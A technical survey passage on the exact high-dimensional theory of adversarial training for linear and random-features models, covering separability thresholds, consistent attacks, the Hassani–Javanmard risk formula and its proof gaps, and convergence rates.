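### When training data stop being robustly separable

In classification, a linear model predicts the sign of θᵀx, so only the direction of θ matters. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, using convex, decreasing losses such as the logistic loss. Their theorems allow correlated features and attacks in general norms. In the simplest case, the coordinates are independent with variance 1, and the attack has a Euclidean budget of ε₀V, where V is the length of μ.

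Call the training data robustly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right even after the worst perturbation. For large systems there is a sharp threshold. Below a certain number of samples per dimension the data are robustly separable with probability tending to one, and above it with probability tending to zero. In terms of a, the cosine of the angle between θ and μ, the threshold is

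(n/d)* = max over a of (1 − a²) / E[ max(0, G − (a − ε₀)V)² ],

where G is a standard Gaussian variable.

The ratio can be read the same way as the constraint in regression. For a fixed direction, the margins on n examples are independent Gaussians with mean aV, and some fall short of the required ε₀V. The expectation in the denominator is the mean squared shortfall. Training can eliminate a total squared shortfall of up to d(1 − a²) by adjusting the part of θ orthogonal to μ. The data are separable if the total squared shortfall for some direction is at most this amount.

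With V = 1, the threshold is 3.70 samples per dimension without an attacker, 1.51 for ε₀ = 0.5 and 0.72 for ε₀ = 1. A data set with two samples per dimension is therefore separable without an attacker, but not when an attacker can move each point by up to half the length of μ.

Below the threshold, gradient descent on the adversarial loss makes the length of θ grow to infinity, while its direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest worst-case margin. When θ is scaled to length 1, an attack with Euclidean budget ε lowers every example's margin by ε, so adversarial training converges to the same classifier as ordinary training. For example, with V = 1 and one sample per dimension, the limiting accuracy is about 70% on clean inputs and about 51% against an attack with ε₀ = 0.5, for every training budget up to about 0.77. With unlimited data, these accuracies would be 84% and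 69%.

Above the threshold, the training budget does matter. In numerical solutions of the limiting equations, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget improves clean accuracy. If the budget limits each coordinate instead, clean accuracy falls as the budget grows while the data are separable, then rises, then falls again. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found no double descent in this model.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the exact limits to labels that depend on the input through a linear score, as in logistic regression, and to training with a penalty on ‖θ‖². Its assumptions include Gaussian features, a covariance matrix with eigenvalues bounded away from zero and infinity, and coefficients whose distribution converges as the dimension grows. For per-coordinate attacks, the limit is found by solving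 a problem in eight scalar variables, and the attack budget must shrink as 1/√d because otherwise the attack always succeeds.

They also prove that when attacks on the inputs are Euclidean and the true parameter vector has length 1, any training budget between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest achievable adversarial error as n/d tends to infinity. In the two-class model with V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, that error is 31%, the complement of the 69% above. In regression, by contrast, the training budget still affects the error with unlimited data, because squared loss depends on the length of θ.

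### Fitting the data exactly, even without noise

Below the threshold a classifier can fit every perturbed training example, but doing so may be a poor choice even when the labels contain no errors. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) first shows this for regression with noiseless targets y = θ₀ᵀx, where ‖θ₀‖ = 1. The attacker may move the input only in directions orthogonal to θ₀, so the correct answer never changes. The paper compares ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the average squared error, with the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly. Both methods train on unperturbed inputs.

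Let R be the ordinary risk and P the squared length of the part of the trained vector orthogonal to θ₀. The adversarial risk converges to

R + ε²P + ε·√(8PR/π).

The limits of R and P are explicit functions of λ and d/n. Ridge regression has a closed-form solution, so the proof needs only random matrix theory, not Gaussian comparison.

With twice as many dimensions as samples and ε = 0.4, exact fitting has an adversarial risk of 0.766, and the best ridge penalty lowers it to 0.746. The improvement is small at this ε but grows as ε increases. At ε = 1, exact fitting has a risk of 1.31, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. A ridge penalty shrinks both the useful and useless parts of the vector, but it shrinks the useless part faster, and the attacker can exploit only the useless part. Ordinary risk weights the two errors equally, and for noiseless data it is lowest with no penalty.

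For classification, Donhauser and colleagues do use the CGMT. They assume that the label depends on a single coordinate and that the attacker's limit per coordinate is ε₀/√d. The theorem gives the limiting risks through another scalar problem, but one cannot tell from the formulas alone which estimator is better. The claim that a penalty helps rests on numerical solutions, in which λ = 1 does better than the exact fit at ε = 0.05. They conjecture that the penalty helps by concentrating the parameters on fewer coordinates.

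### Which directions can be defended for free

When all directions are statistically alike, adversarial training has little basis for favoring some over others. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) divide the coordinates into blocks that differ in variance, in relevance to the label and in how far the attacker can move them. The defender chooses separately how strongly training protects each block. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are noisy signs of θ₀ᵀx.

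The adversarial error is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. Both converge to formulas that depend on eight coupled equations. The proof constructs an approximate message passing algorithm instead of using the CGMT. This iterative algorithm solves the training problem, and its progress on large Gaussian data follows a short deterministic recursion.

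With a single block, adversarial training changes both the clean and the adversarial error by at most a constant times d/n, so its effect disappears as the amount of data grows. With noiseless labels, standard Gaussian inputs, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and unlimited data, the trained direction is exactly right and the clean error is zero. The adversarial error is still 38%, because 38% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary.

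Tanner and colleagues prove that when two blocks differ in robustness, moving protection towards the more fragile one can raise the clean error and lower the boundary error. The adversarial error falls overall if the attacker's budget is small enough.

In their numerical solutions, the effect of adversarial training depends on how the attacker's strongest directions align with θ₀. Where these directions are on average orthogonal to θ₀, a large enough training budget drives the boundary error to zero and leaves only the clean error, because training removes weight only from uninformative features. Where the strongest direction is aligned with θ₀, removing weight from it destroys information about the label. The adversarial error is then lowest at an intermediate training budget, which the defender has to find by validation.

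### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The 38% error just described comes from a classifier identical to the truth. Every successful attack on it also moves the input across the true boundary, so the correct label changes along with the prediction. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026; first version 2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases from real failures. They call an attack consistent if it flips the model's prediction but leaves the true score θ₀ᵀx unchanged, which for a linear truth means that the perturbation δ is orthogonal to θ₀. This is stricter than preserving the label, because it also excludes attacks that change the score without crossing the true boundary. The resulting error is therefore a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks, and the usual adversarial error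 is an upper bound.

Under a Euclidean budget, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε·‖θ⊥‖ ≥ |θᵀx|,

where θ⊥ is the part of θ orthogonal to θ₀. For standard Gaussian inputs and a model at cosine m to the truth, the probability of this is 2Φ(ε√(1 − m²)) − 1, where Φ now stands for the standard Gaussian distribution function. At ε = 1 and m = 0.5, 61% of inputs have a consistent attack, compared with 68% for an attacker free to move in any direction. At m = 0.99 the figure drops to 11%, while the unrestricted attacker still succeeds on 68%.

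If the true labels contain no noise, a consistent attacker with budget ε causes exactly the same error as an unrestricted attacker with budget ε√(1 − m²), in every dimension. For norms other than the Euclidean norm, a ratio of distances in the dual norm replaces the square root.

For a trained model, m depends on the sample. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the consistent error still converges to a deterministic limit when n and d grow in proportion, for isotropic Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule. In one case they plot, consistent attacks flip about half the labels at a Euclidean length of about 1, while the inputs have length √d. As n/d grows, the consistent error falls faster than the usual one, because the trained direction approaches the true one and leaves a consistent attacker less of a gap between them to exploit. But the consistent error does not reach zero at any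 finite ratio, because for the kinds of true parameters they consider, even the best possible estimator stays at some angle to θ₀, and no training method removes the attacks that this angle allows.

Adding parameters can change how much an attacker can move the model's output. In a second model, the true label depends on d hidden coordinates z, the learner sees p features x = Fz + noise, where F is a fixed matrix, and the attacker perturbs z. If p exceeds d, some directions in feature space do not respond to z. Parameter weight on those directions makes the output vary more from input to input, but the attacker cannot change the output through them, so consistent attacks become rarer. The robust training problem in this model also has an exact limit, given by a longer system of equations. The features here are linear in z, whereas a random features network passes z through a nonlinear function,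 which leaves its worst-case input without a closed form.

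## Theorems on trained random features models: the adversarial risk converges to a formula

In high dimensions, the worst-case input of a random features network has a closed form, up to a vanishing error. Hassani and Javanmard use this to find the exact limit of the adversarial risk after adversarial training. Their theorem (preprint 2022, *Annals of Statistics* 2024) assumes standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and targets y = βᵀx + noise, where β has length 1 and the noise has variance σ². The activation is the shifted ReLU, s(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π). The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, and training chooses the second-layer coefficients θ to minimise the worst-case squared loss.

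In the proportional regime, the deterministic limit of the adversarial risk is

M² + ε²G² + 2√(2/π)·ε·M·G.

Here M² is the limit of the trained network's ordinary risk, and G² is the limit of the average squared length of its gradient with respect to the input. The formula is the same as the linear model's, with G in place of ‖θ‖. As in linear regression, M and G come from a convex-concave min-max problem in five scalars, which a computer can solve quickly. The problem depends only on N/d, n/d, σ² and ε.

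The proof turns the network into a linear model with Gaussian features in three steps. A fourth step applies the CGMT.

### The best attack follows the gradient

Call a hidden unit active at x if wₗᵀx > 0. Its contribution to the output, θₗ·s(wₗᵀx), is linear in the input while the unit is active and constant while it is not. If no unit switched between the two states within the attacker's reach, the output would be linear there, with gradient

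∇f(x) = Σ θₗwₗ, summed over the active units.

The attacker would then spend the whole budget along this gradient, and the worst-case misfit would be |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖.

An attacker with ε = 1 could switch any one of the 68% of units for which wₗᵀx lies between −1 and 1, but not all of them at once. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the first-layer weights wₗ. The squared changes (wₗᵀδ)² add up to at most ‖W‖²ε², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. When N/d = 6, ‖W‖² is about 12. In a network with 60,000 units and 10,000 input coordinates, an attack of length 1 can therefore change wₗᵀx by more than 0.1 for at most about 1,200 units, or 2%. About 8% of units start within 0.1 of the switching point, so at least 90% keep their state. The fraction that can switch tends to zero as the system grows.

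The switching units could still matter if they contributed most of the output. Suppose the first coefficient equals 1, the rest are zero, and the input satisfies w₁ᵀx = −0.5. The gradient at that input is zero, but an attack of length 1 can raise the output by 0.5. The formula therefore requires a bound on the largest coefficient. Hassani and Javanmard prove that after training every coefficient is at most a constant times √(log(d)/d).

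The proof works by adding a hidden unit to a trained network. The new unit's direction is independent of the existing misfits, so its feature is almost uncorrelated with them, and the training loss changes very little as the unit's coefficient moves away from zero. A small ridge penalty, which the proof adds to the training loss, then keeps this coefficient small. By symmetry, the same bound holds for every unit.

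Given this bound, the error in the simplified expression for the worst-case misfit tends to zero uniformly over all the allowed coefficients.

### Gradient lengths agree across the training set

The training loss is now, up to a vanishing error, the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖)². The gradient differs between training examples because each input activates a different set of units, but Hassani and Javanmard prove that the gradients have almost the same length. For all allowed θ simultaneously, ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² lies within 1/log(d) of a common value, except on a vanishing fraction of the training examples.

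The common value is easy to find. Each unit is active for half of all inputs, so the average gradient is ½Wᵀθ, which contributes ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² to the mean squared length. The switching of units between inputs contributes another ¼‖θ‖². In the limit,

G² = ¼·(‖Wᵀθ‖² + ‖θ‖²).

For example, if all N coefficients have the same size and random signs, and ‖θ‖ = 1, the gradient has length close to √½, or about 0.71, at almost every input, because half the units are active at any input and their directions are nearly orthogonal. If only one coefficient is nonzero, the gradient has length 1 at half the inputs and 0 at the other half, however large N is. This step therefore needs the bound on the largest coefficient, as the previous step did.

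In the theorem, worst-case inputs concentrate in the sense that each unit of attack budget changes the output by almost the same amount at nearly every training point. The attack directions do not concentrate, so an attacker still has to choose a new perturbation for each input. In the example with random signs, only a quarter of the units are active at both of two unrelated inputs, and the gradients at those inputs point about 60 degrees apart.

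The result is useful after training because it holds simultaneously for all the θ it covers. The trained coefficients depend on the training inputs, so a statement about one θ fixed in advance would not apply to them. This is why most results on untrained networks do not extend to trained ones. For a fixed θ, the training examples are independent, and it is extremely unlikely that a noticeable fraction of them have unusual gradients. This probability remains negligible even when multiplied by the number of points in a fine grid of parameter vectors, which grows exponentially with the size of the system. A few examples may still have unusual gradients, but they have little effect on the average loss because every gradient has bounded length.

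Two details in the preprint's proof of this step need repair. One estimate, for a sum over pairs of hidden units, fails when a unit is paired with itself. The missing terms add about 0.09·‖θ‖² to the squared length of the gradient. This is not small, but it is almost the same at every input, so the length still concentrates. The preprint also builds its grid from all vectors of bounded length, including those with one large coefficient, for which the lengths do not concentrate. Taking the grid points only from vectors with small coefficients fixes this. Neither repair changes the conclusion.

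### Gaussian features replace the nonlinear ones

Once the gradient lengths are equal, the training loss is the average of (|yᵢ − θᵀs(Wxᵢ)| + εG)², where s acts on each coordinate of Wxᵢ and the penalty εG is the same for every example. This is a regression on the features s(Wxᵢ), which are far from Gaussian. For example, a ReLU feature takes its lowest value, −0.40, at half of all inputs.

The next step splits the activation into three parts,

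s(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + μ₂s⊥(z).

For a standard Gaussian variable g, the constants are μ₀ = E[s(g)] = 0, μ₁ = E[g·s(g)] = ½ and μ₂ = √(¼ − 1/(2π)), or about 0.30. The remainder s⊥(g) has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with g. Gaussian equivalence replaces the remainders of all N units with a vector u of independent standard Gaussian variables, so that the features become

½Wx + 0.30·u.

No single feature resembles its replacement. The equivalence works because the loss depends only on the weighted sum θᵀs(Wx), which adds up many weakly dependent terms, none of them large. By a central limit theorem, this sum and the target βᵀx have almost the same joint distribution as their Gaussian counterparts. The ordinary risk is then

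M² = σ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² + (¼ − 1/(2π))·‖θ‖².

In the last term, the nonlinear part of the network acts as pure noise because it doesn't help predict a linear target. This term has a coefficient of about 0.09, whereas ‖θ‖² enters G² with a coefficient of 0.25. A large ‖θ‖ can therefore make the network much easier to attack while adding only moderately to the ordinary risk.

The proof extends the replacement to the training set by swapping the features of one training example at a time. The parameters trained without that example are independent of it, so the central limit theorem applies to them. A Taylor expansion then shows how much the minimum of the loss changes when the example is added back. Each swap changes the expected minimum by much less than 1/n, so the total change from all n swaps vanishes in the limit.

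This shows that the two models have the same minimum training loss, but the adversarial risk depends on the minimiser. To compare the minimisers, the proof adds multiples of ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² and ‖θ‖² to both losses. The minimum values are still equal for every choice of the multiples, so the two trained models must have the same value of M.

Earlier proofs of Gaussian equivalence for ordinary training did not cover this case. Hassani and Javanmard adapt an argument by Hong Hu and Yue Lu that requires an odd activation with three bounded derivatives. The ReLU is neither odd nor differentiable at zero, and the adversarial loss contains an extra term, so Hassani and Javanmard use a different central limit theorem and smooth the loss before expanding it.

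If the activation is not odd, the equivalence with Gaussian features can fail. For example, when every coefficient in θ equals 1/√N, the output grows with the length of x, which adds about N/(4πd) to its variance, or 0.48 when N/d = 6. The Gaussian features have no such component. The equivalence holds only if the sum of the coefficients is much smaller than √d, and the ridge penalty in the proof has a second part to ensure this.

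The adversarial risk depends on gradients as well as outputs, and related work supports replacing both with a Gaussian equivalent. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies models trained on the target's gradients as well as its values, without an attacker. In a numerical check with d = 500 and 2,000 fresh inputs, a Gaussian model closely reproduced the distribution of the trained network's outputs and of low-dimensional projections of its gradients. The model needed independent noise terms for the outputs and the gradients.

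*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) finds that, even without an attacker, Gaussian equivalence can fail for random features under quadratic scaling, where the numbers of samples and features grow like d² instead of d. We should therefore not expect the theorem on adversarial training to carry over to data sets that are very large compared with the dimension.

### The limit from Gaussian comparison

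With Gaussian features and equal gradient lengths, the data matrix enters the loss only through the misfits, so the CGMT applies. If each example kept its own gradient length, the data would appear in the loss a second time, in a form the theorem does not allow.

The best linear prediction of y from the Gaussian features, with unlimited data, leaves an error of variance S² = σ² + b. The approximation error b depends only on the width of the network:

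| Units per input dimension, N/d | Approximation error b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 0.012 |

For the trained network, M² = S² + α², where α measures how far θ is from this best predictor. As in linear regression, training pulls the misfits towards zero, and α limits how far it can pull them. The mean squared change in the misfits can be at most (N/n)·α². To fit every example exactly, training has to remove all of M², which requires

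S² + α² ≤ (N/n)·α².

This is possible only if N > n, and then α² must be at least S²/(N/n − 1). Just above N = n, an exact fit therefore has a very large error on new data. Just below N = n, ordinary least squares also has a very large error, with M² = S²/(1 − N/n). For n/d = 3 and σ² = 0.5, its risk is 1.6 at N/n = 0.5 and 6.6 at N/n = 0.9. The large errors on both sides of N = n form the peak of the double descent curve.

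Near N = n, coefficients large enough to fit the data also give the network a steep gradient, which an attacker can exploit, so adversarial training fits the data less closely. The limiting problem must track α and G jointly, which accounts for some of its five scalars. Both quantities depend on the first layer only through the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The distribution of these eigenvalues converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the first layer affects the limit only through N/d. The minimum training loss converges by the same argument, so the robust generalisation gap also has a deterministic limit.

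### The order of two limits

The ridge penalty in the proof is

(ζ/2)·(‖θ‖² + √(log d)·(Σθₗ)²/d),

where ζ is a small positive number. Hassani and Javanmard let d go to infinity with ζ fixed and then let ζ go to zero. The theorem, however, is about networks trained with ζ = 0 from the start, which means taking the limits in the opposite order.

The order of the limits d → ∞ and ζ → 0 can matter. For example, dζ/(1 + dζ) tends to 1 as d grows for every positive ζ, but it is 0 for every d when ζ = 0. To exclude this, the proof would need estimates that hold equally well for all small ζ, but those in the preprint get worse as ζ shrinks. The bound on the length of θ grows like 1/√ζ. The bounds on its largest coefficient and on the distance between the minimisers of the original and simplified losses grow like 1/ζ.

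The appendix relies on the continuity of the scalar problem's solution when it sets ζ to zero. Continuity shows that the limits approach the stated formula as the penalty shrinks to zero, but it does not show that the risk of a network trained without a penalty converges to the same number.

The conclusion is probably still right, because the attack itself acts as a penalty, as it does in linear regression. Since G² is at least ‖θ‖²/4, the same argument shows that the minimiser of the simplified loss has length at most about 2√(1 + σ²)/ε, even when ζ = 0. Similar bounds for the largest coefficient and for the distance between the minimisers would fill most of the gap in the proof. Simulations without the penalty also agree closely with the formula. However, the preprint's argument establishes convergence only for training with a small, fixed ridge penalty.

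### What each step needs

Each step depends on features of the setting that a trained network may lack.

| Step | Indispensable condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack follows the gradient | A Euclidean budget that stays fixed as d grows | A fixed budget per coordinate allows attacks of length ε√d, which can switch a constant fraction of the units |
| Gradient lengths agree | Many nearly orthogonal first-layer directions | If all units share one direction w, the gradient has one length where wᵀx is positive and another where it is negative |
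| Gaussian equivalence | Small coefficients whose sum is also small | The output can keep the shape of a single ReLU feature or vary with the length of the input |
| Gaussian comparison | A loss that is convex in the trained parameters | Training the first layer as well makes the loss non-convex, and the upper bound on the minimum is lost |

The proof uses the exact shape of the ReLU to describe the attack, but this condition is a convenience, since a smooth activation would also be nearly linear over small changes in wₗᵀx. The independence of the first layer from the data is harder to drop, because it makes the directions nearly orthogonal and lets the central limit theorem apply. Ordinary training of all layers destroys this independence.

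### Wider networks can be less robust

Hassani and Javanmard solve the scalar problem for a range of widths and budgets. Without an attacker, the formula reproduces the usual double descent curve, with a peak at N = n and the lowest risk in the limit of infinite width. With an attacker, the peak is to the right of N = n and moves further right as ε grows.

With three samples per dimension, noiseless targets and ε up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite overparametrisation ratio above 1 and rises again beyond it. The same happens at σ² = 0.5 for ε up to 0.05. For ε of 1 or more, the risk rises with width, peaks and then falls, but at every width it stays above 1 + σ², the risk of always predicting zero.

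The effect persists with more data per dimension if the width grows along with the data. In one case with a weak attacker (ε = 0.1), the risk rises with N/n over the whole range when n/d is 100 or 1,000. The approximation errors above help explain this. At n/d = 1,000, a network with N/n = 0.1 already has 100 units per input dimension, which is more than enough to represent a linear target. More units add little accuracy but give training more ways to fit the noise and the approximation error.

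A trained network can lose to the zero predictor, which Hassani and Javanmard find somewhat surprising. It is less surprising given how little any predictor of this kind could gain. If the network computed exactly c·βᵀx, with no overfitting or nonlinear noise, the linear model's formula would give its adversarial risk. At ε = 1 with noiseless targets, the lowest value is 0.90, at c = ½, compared with 1 for the zero predictor. The lowest value is at c = 0 once ε reaches √(π/2)/√(1 + σ²), which is 1.25 without noise and 1.02 at σ² = 0.5. The trained network cannot do better than this idealised one, because overfitting and nonlinear noise only increase M and G. At ε = 2, therefore, every nonzero predictor of this kind loses to the zero predictor. The ε = 1 results are more informative, because an improvement of up to 10% is possible without noise, but training on three samples per dimension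 does not achieve it.

The formula also explains why the risk falls again for very wide networks. When N is much larger than n, the network can fit all the training targets through the nonlinear parts of its features, using very small coefficients. Its gradient at the training points is then almost zero, so attacks on them do little damage. The linear response ½Wᵀθ is the part that generalises to new inputs, but an attacker can exploit its slope, and it is no longer needed to fit the training data. For any fixed ε > 0, the network's predictions on new inputs shrink towards zero as N/n grows, and its adversarial risk tends to 1 + σ².

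This happens slowly. At ε = 1, with noiseless targets and three samples per dimension, the limiting risk is still about 1.24 at N/n = 100. The network's worst-case loss on its training set is close to zero there, so nearly all of its adversarial risk is robust generalisation gap.

### Unlimited data

With unlimited data, extra width cannot hurt a learner that minimises the adversarial risk. Setting the additional coefficients of a wider network to zero recovers any narrower one, so the wider network's lowest possible risk is no higher. The harm from width that Hassani and Javanmard find must therefore come from finite samples, and it cannot appear in analyses that start from infinite data.

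Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) worked in that limit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, with the feature dimension fixed. Their attacker can shift the whole distribution of inputs by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, so it can move some inputs a long way and leave others alone. They derive the best possible tradeoffs between ordinary and adversarial risk for random features regression, as well as for linear regression and classification, and find that the two risks conflict. As in the linear model with unlimited data, this conflict does not come from sampling error.

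In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022), Dohmatob and Bietti also assume infinite samples, but they study a quadratic target and wide networks in high dimensions. They cover networks at initialization, fully trained networks, and "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. They find that robustness gets worse as test error improves, because a network that approximates the target better is also more sensitive to its input. A badly scaled random initialization can also make lazily trained networks less robust. For the linear target in Hassani and Javanmard's theorem, approximation is a minor problem once N/d is large, and most of the damage comes from fitting a finite sample.

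## How fast the adversarial risk approaches its limit, and whether the known rates are tight

The exact formulas for linear and random features models hold only in the limit of infinitely large systems. To use one at d = 100 or d = 10,000, we need a rate, meaning a bound on the deviation from the limit that shrinks in a known way as d grows.

A known rate can be correct but much slower than the true rate. It is tight if a matching lower bound shows that deviations of that order occur. A central limit theorem also gives the constant and the shape of the distribution.

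### What a tight rate looks like

Ordinary least squares can be worked out by hand. We use n = 2d samples, noise variance 1 and ‖θ₀‖ = 1, as in the earlier table for linear regression. The squared error ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² has mean d/(n − d − 1), which is 1.01 at d = 100 and approaches 1 as d grows. Its standard deviation is about 2/√d, or 0.2 at d = 100. Putting these fluctuations into the formula for the adversarial risk at a budget of 0.5, where the limit is 4.10, gives a standard deviation of about 4.3/√d, or 0.43 at d = 100 and 0.043 at d = 10,000.

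The rate is 1/√d because the squared error is a sum of d nearly independent pieces, each of size about 1/d and varying by a similar amount. The sum stays near a constant, with random fluctuations of order √d · (1/d) = 1/√d. No theorem can therefore give a bound of smaller order on the deviation of a single training run. The average over many runs is much closer to the limit, with an error of order 1/d.

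A tight result can also describe the size of an error without involving a limit. The LASSO is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, a quantity that also appears in the adversarial loss under a per-coordinate attack. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (Lecué and Shang, 2026) studies the LASSO without an attacker. For Gaussian data, it gives an explicit expression r² and proves that the squared estimation error lies between two constant multiples of r² with high probability. These bounds give the order of the error for each true parameter vector, whereas older results mostly gave upper bounds for the worst case. The constants are unspecified, so the bounds do not determine how much the error varies from one sample to the next.

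### The error terms in the random features proof

Hassani and Javanmard state explicit error terms for the first two of their four proof steps, which are the closed form for the attack and the agreement of gradient lengths. The next table evaluates those terms with every unknown constant set to 1, so the entries show how fast the bounds shrink but are not actual errors. Logarithms are natural.

| Term | d = 100 | d = 10⁶ | d = 10¹² |
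|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the attack formula, log(d)/d^(1/6) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Chance that this bound fails at a given input, 1/(log d)² | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Tolerance for the squared gradient length, 1/log(d) | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Share of training points outside that tolerance | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Natural size of Gaussian fluctuations, 1/√d | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The first expression actually grows until d is about 400, and it does not drop below 0.1 until d is around 2 · 10¹⁵.

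The exponent 1/6 comes from the earlier count of hidden units that an attack can switch, with a general threshold τ in place of 0.1. Roughly Nτ units start within τ of switching, and the attack can move at most a constant times 1/τ² units by more than τ. With N proportional to d, the two counts balance at τ = d^(−1/3), where both are of order d^(2/3). The damage from these units is at most a constant times the largest coefficient times the square root of their number. The largest coefficient is of order √(log(d)/d), so the product is of order d^(−1/6), apart from logarithms.

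Even for a million input coordinates, putting in the actual constants gives an error bound nearly as large as the attack's effect on the output. For d = 10⁶, N/d = 6 and an attack of length 1, τ = 0.01. About 48,000 of the six million units start within 0.01 of switching, and the attack can move at most about 120,000 units by more than that. If all the coefficients have the same size and ‖θ‖ = 1, the error bound is about 0.6, while the attack changes the output by about 0.7 when the signs of the coefficients are random.

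The true error is probably much smaller than the bound, which has to hold for every perturbation within the budget. An attacker who uses the whole budget on the units nearest their switching points can make the linear approximation wrong by about d^(−1/6), which matches the bound's exponent, but gives up the much larger gain from following the gradient. For coefficients of similar size and a gradient of length around 1, a rough calculation of the best compromise suggests that an attacker can exceed the formula's value only by something of order d^(−1/2). Proving this would require showing that the trained coefficients behave like typical ones.

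The bound on how closely gradient lengths agree is even weaker. For a tolerance γ, Hassani and Javanmard bound the share of deviating training points by a constant times 1/√(log(dγ²)). With γ = 1/log(d) and a constant of 1, this bound falls below 10% only when d exceeds 10⁴⁷. For one fixed vector of well-spread coefficients, the squared gradient length typically varies by about 1/√d. At d = 10⁶, where γ is about 0.07, a deviation of that size would be dozens of standard deviations, and practically no training point should show one.

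The bound converges slowly because it must hold for all the allowed coefficient vectors at once. Suppose a single training point deviates with probability p. The chance that a share s of n points all deviate is roughly p^(sn). For the bound to hold across a grid of exponentially many vectors, this chance must be smaller than e^(−Cn) for some constant C, so s must be at least C/log(1/p). Even if p shrinks like a power of 1/d, this minimum share shrinks only like 1/log(d).

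Hassani and Javanmard prove convergence for the remaining two steps, Gaussian equivalence and Gaussian comparison, but do not state a rate. Hu and Lu's argument gives a rate in terms of the largest coefficient, but it does not cover the ReLU. The proof as a whole therefore gives no usable error bar for any real network.

### From the optimal value to the location of the optimum

Gaussian comparison does not have to be asymptotic. The two tail bounds of the CGMT hold at every size, and adding them gives, for any number a and any t > 0,

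P(|Φ − a| > t) ≤ 2·P(|φ − a| ≥ t),

where Φ is the optimal value of the original problem and φ that of the auxiliary one. Suppose φ is roughly Gaussian around a with standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 1,000, a miss of more than 0.1 has probability 0.16% for φ, and therefore at most 0.32% for Φ. At d = 100 the same calculation gives 63%, which is useless.

This controls the minimum training loss, but the adversarial risk depends on the minimiser. The restriction argument used earlier locates the minimiser with an error of order the square root of the error in the minimum loss. Let b be a scalar such as the length of the parameter vector, and suppose the limiting objective rises from its minimum at b* like ½(b − b*)². Suppose also that the random problem's optimal values, with and without restrictions on b, are within η of their limits. If b is restricted to points further than r from b*, the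 minimum is at least ½r² − η above the limiting optimum. The unrestricted minimum is at most η above it. The true minimiser must therefore lie within r of b* once ½r² exceeds 2η, or equivalently once r exceeds 2√η.

With η = 1/√d, the location is accurate to about 2/d^(1/4), which is 0.2 at d = 10,000 and 0.02 at d = 10⁸. Each additional correct digit requires 10,000 times as many dimensions. If the attack formula's error of log(d)/d^(1/6) were the only error in the value, getting the location to within 0.1 would take about 10²⁶ dimensions.

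Accuracy in value alone cannot guarantee a better rate for the minimiser. The functions ½b² and max(½b², η) never differ by more than η, yet the second is flat out to a distance of √(2η), so its minimiser could be anywhere in that range. Convexity does not help, since both functions are convex. In an actual regression, though, the random error is usually smooth in b, and then the minimiser moves much less, so a rate derived from accuracy in value is valid but loose. In least squares, for example, the squared error fluctuates by 2/√d rather than by order d^(−1/4).

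Agterberg and Vidal (2025), in *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing*, use a CGMT argument to derive explicit probability bounds. They estimate a symmetric d × d matrix of low rank k from noisy linear measurements, with no attacker. For large enough samples, they bound the probability that a summary of the estimate deviates by more than t plus a small bias, and one term of the bound is exp(−c·d·k·t⁴)/t². The square-root loss would produce this fourth power, because a deviation of t in location corresponds to a deviation of t² in value, which a Gaussian tail squares again. At t = 0.1, d·k must be 100 times larger to give the same exponent as a bound with t² in place of t⁴. Nobody seems to have published a comparable bound for adversarial training.

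### A rate of almost 1/√d for stochastic gradient descent

Sabelli follows the training algorithm itself instead of comparing optimal values. The model depends on the input only through θᵀx, and the attacker's perturbation is bounded in Euclidean norm. Each step of stochastic gradient descent draws a fresh example, finds the worst perturbation exactly, and updates the parameters using the gradient of the resulting loss with step size γ/d, where γ is the learning rate and d is the input dimension. After t·d steps, the algorithm has seen t examples per input dimension.

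The theorem says that for every exponent a below ½ and every fixed training time T, key statistics stay within

C·d^(−a)

of a deterministic path at all times up to T, with overwhelming probability. The constant C does not depend on d. The statistics include the adversarial risk, the length of θ and its distance from the parameters with the lowest adversarial risk. The path solves a system of coupled differential equations, which a computer can integrate.

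A heuristic argument suggests that the exponent ½ is essentially the best possible. Each step changes a statistic such as ‖θ‖² by a random amount of order 1/d. Over t·d steps, these changes add up to about √(td)/d, or √(t/d). Unless they cancel, deviations of order 1/√d occur, and no exponent above ½ is possible. A proof would need a lower bound on the variance. Ignoring constants, d^(−0.49) is about 0.001 at d = 10⁶, compared with 1.4 for the attack formula in the random features proof.

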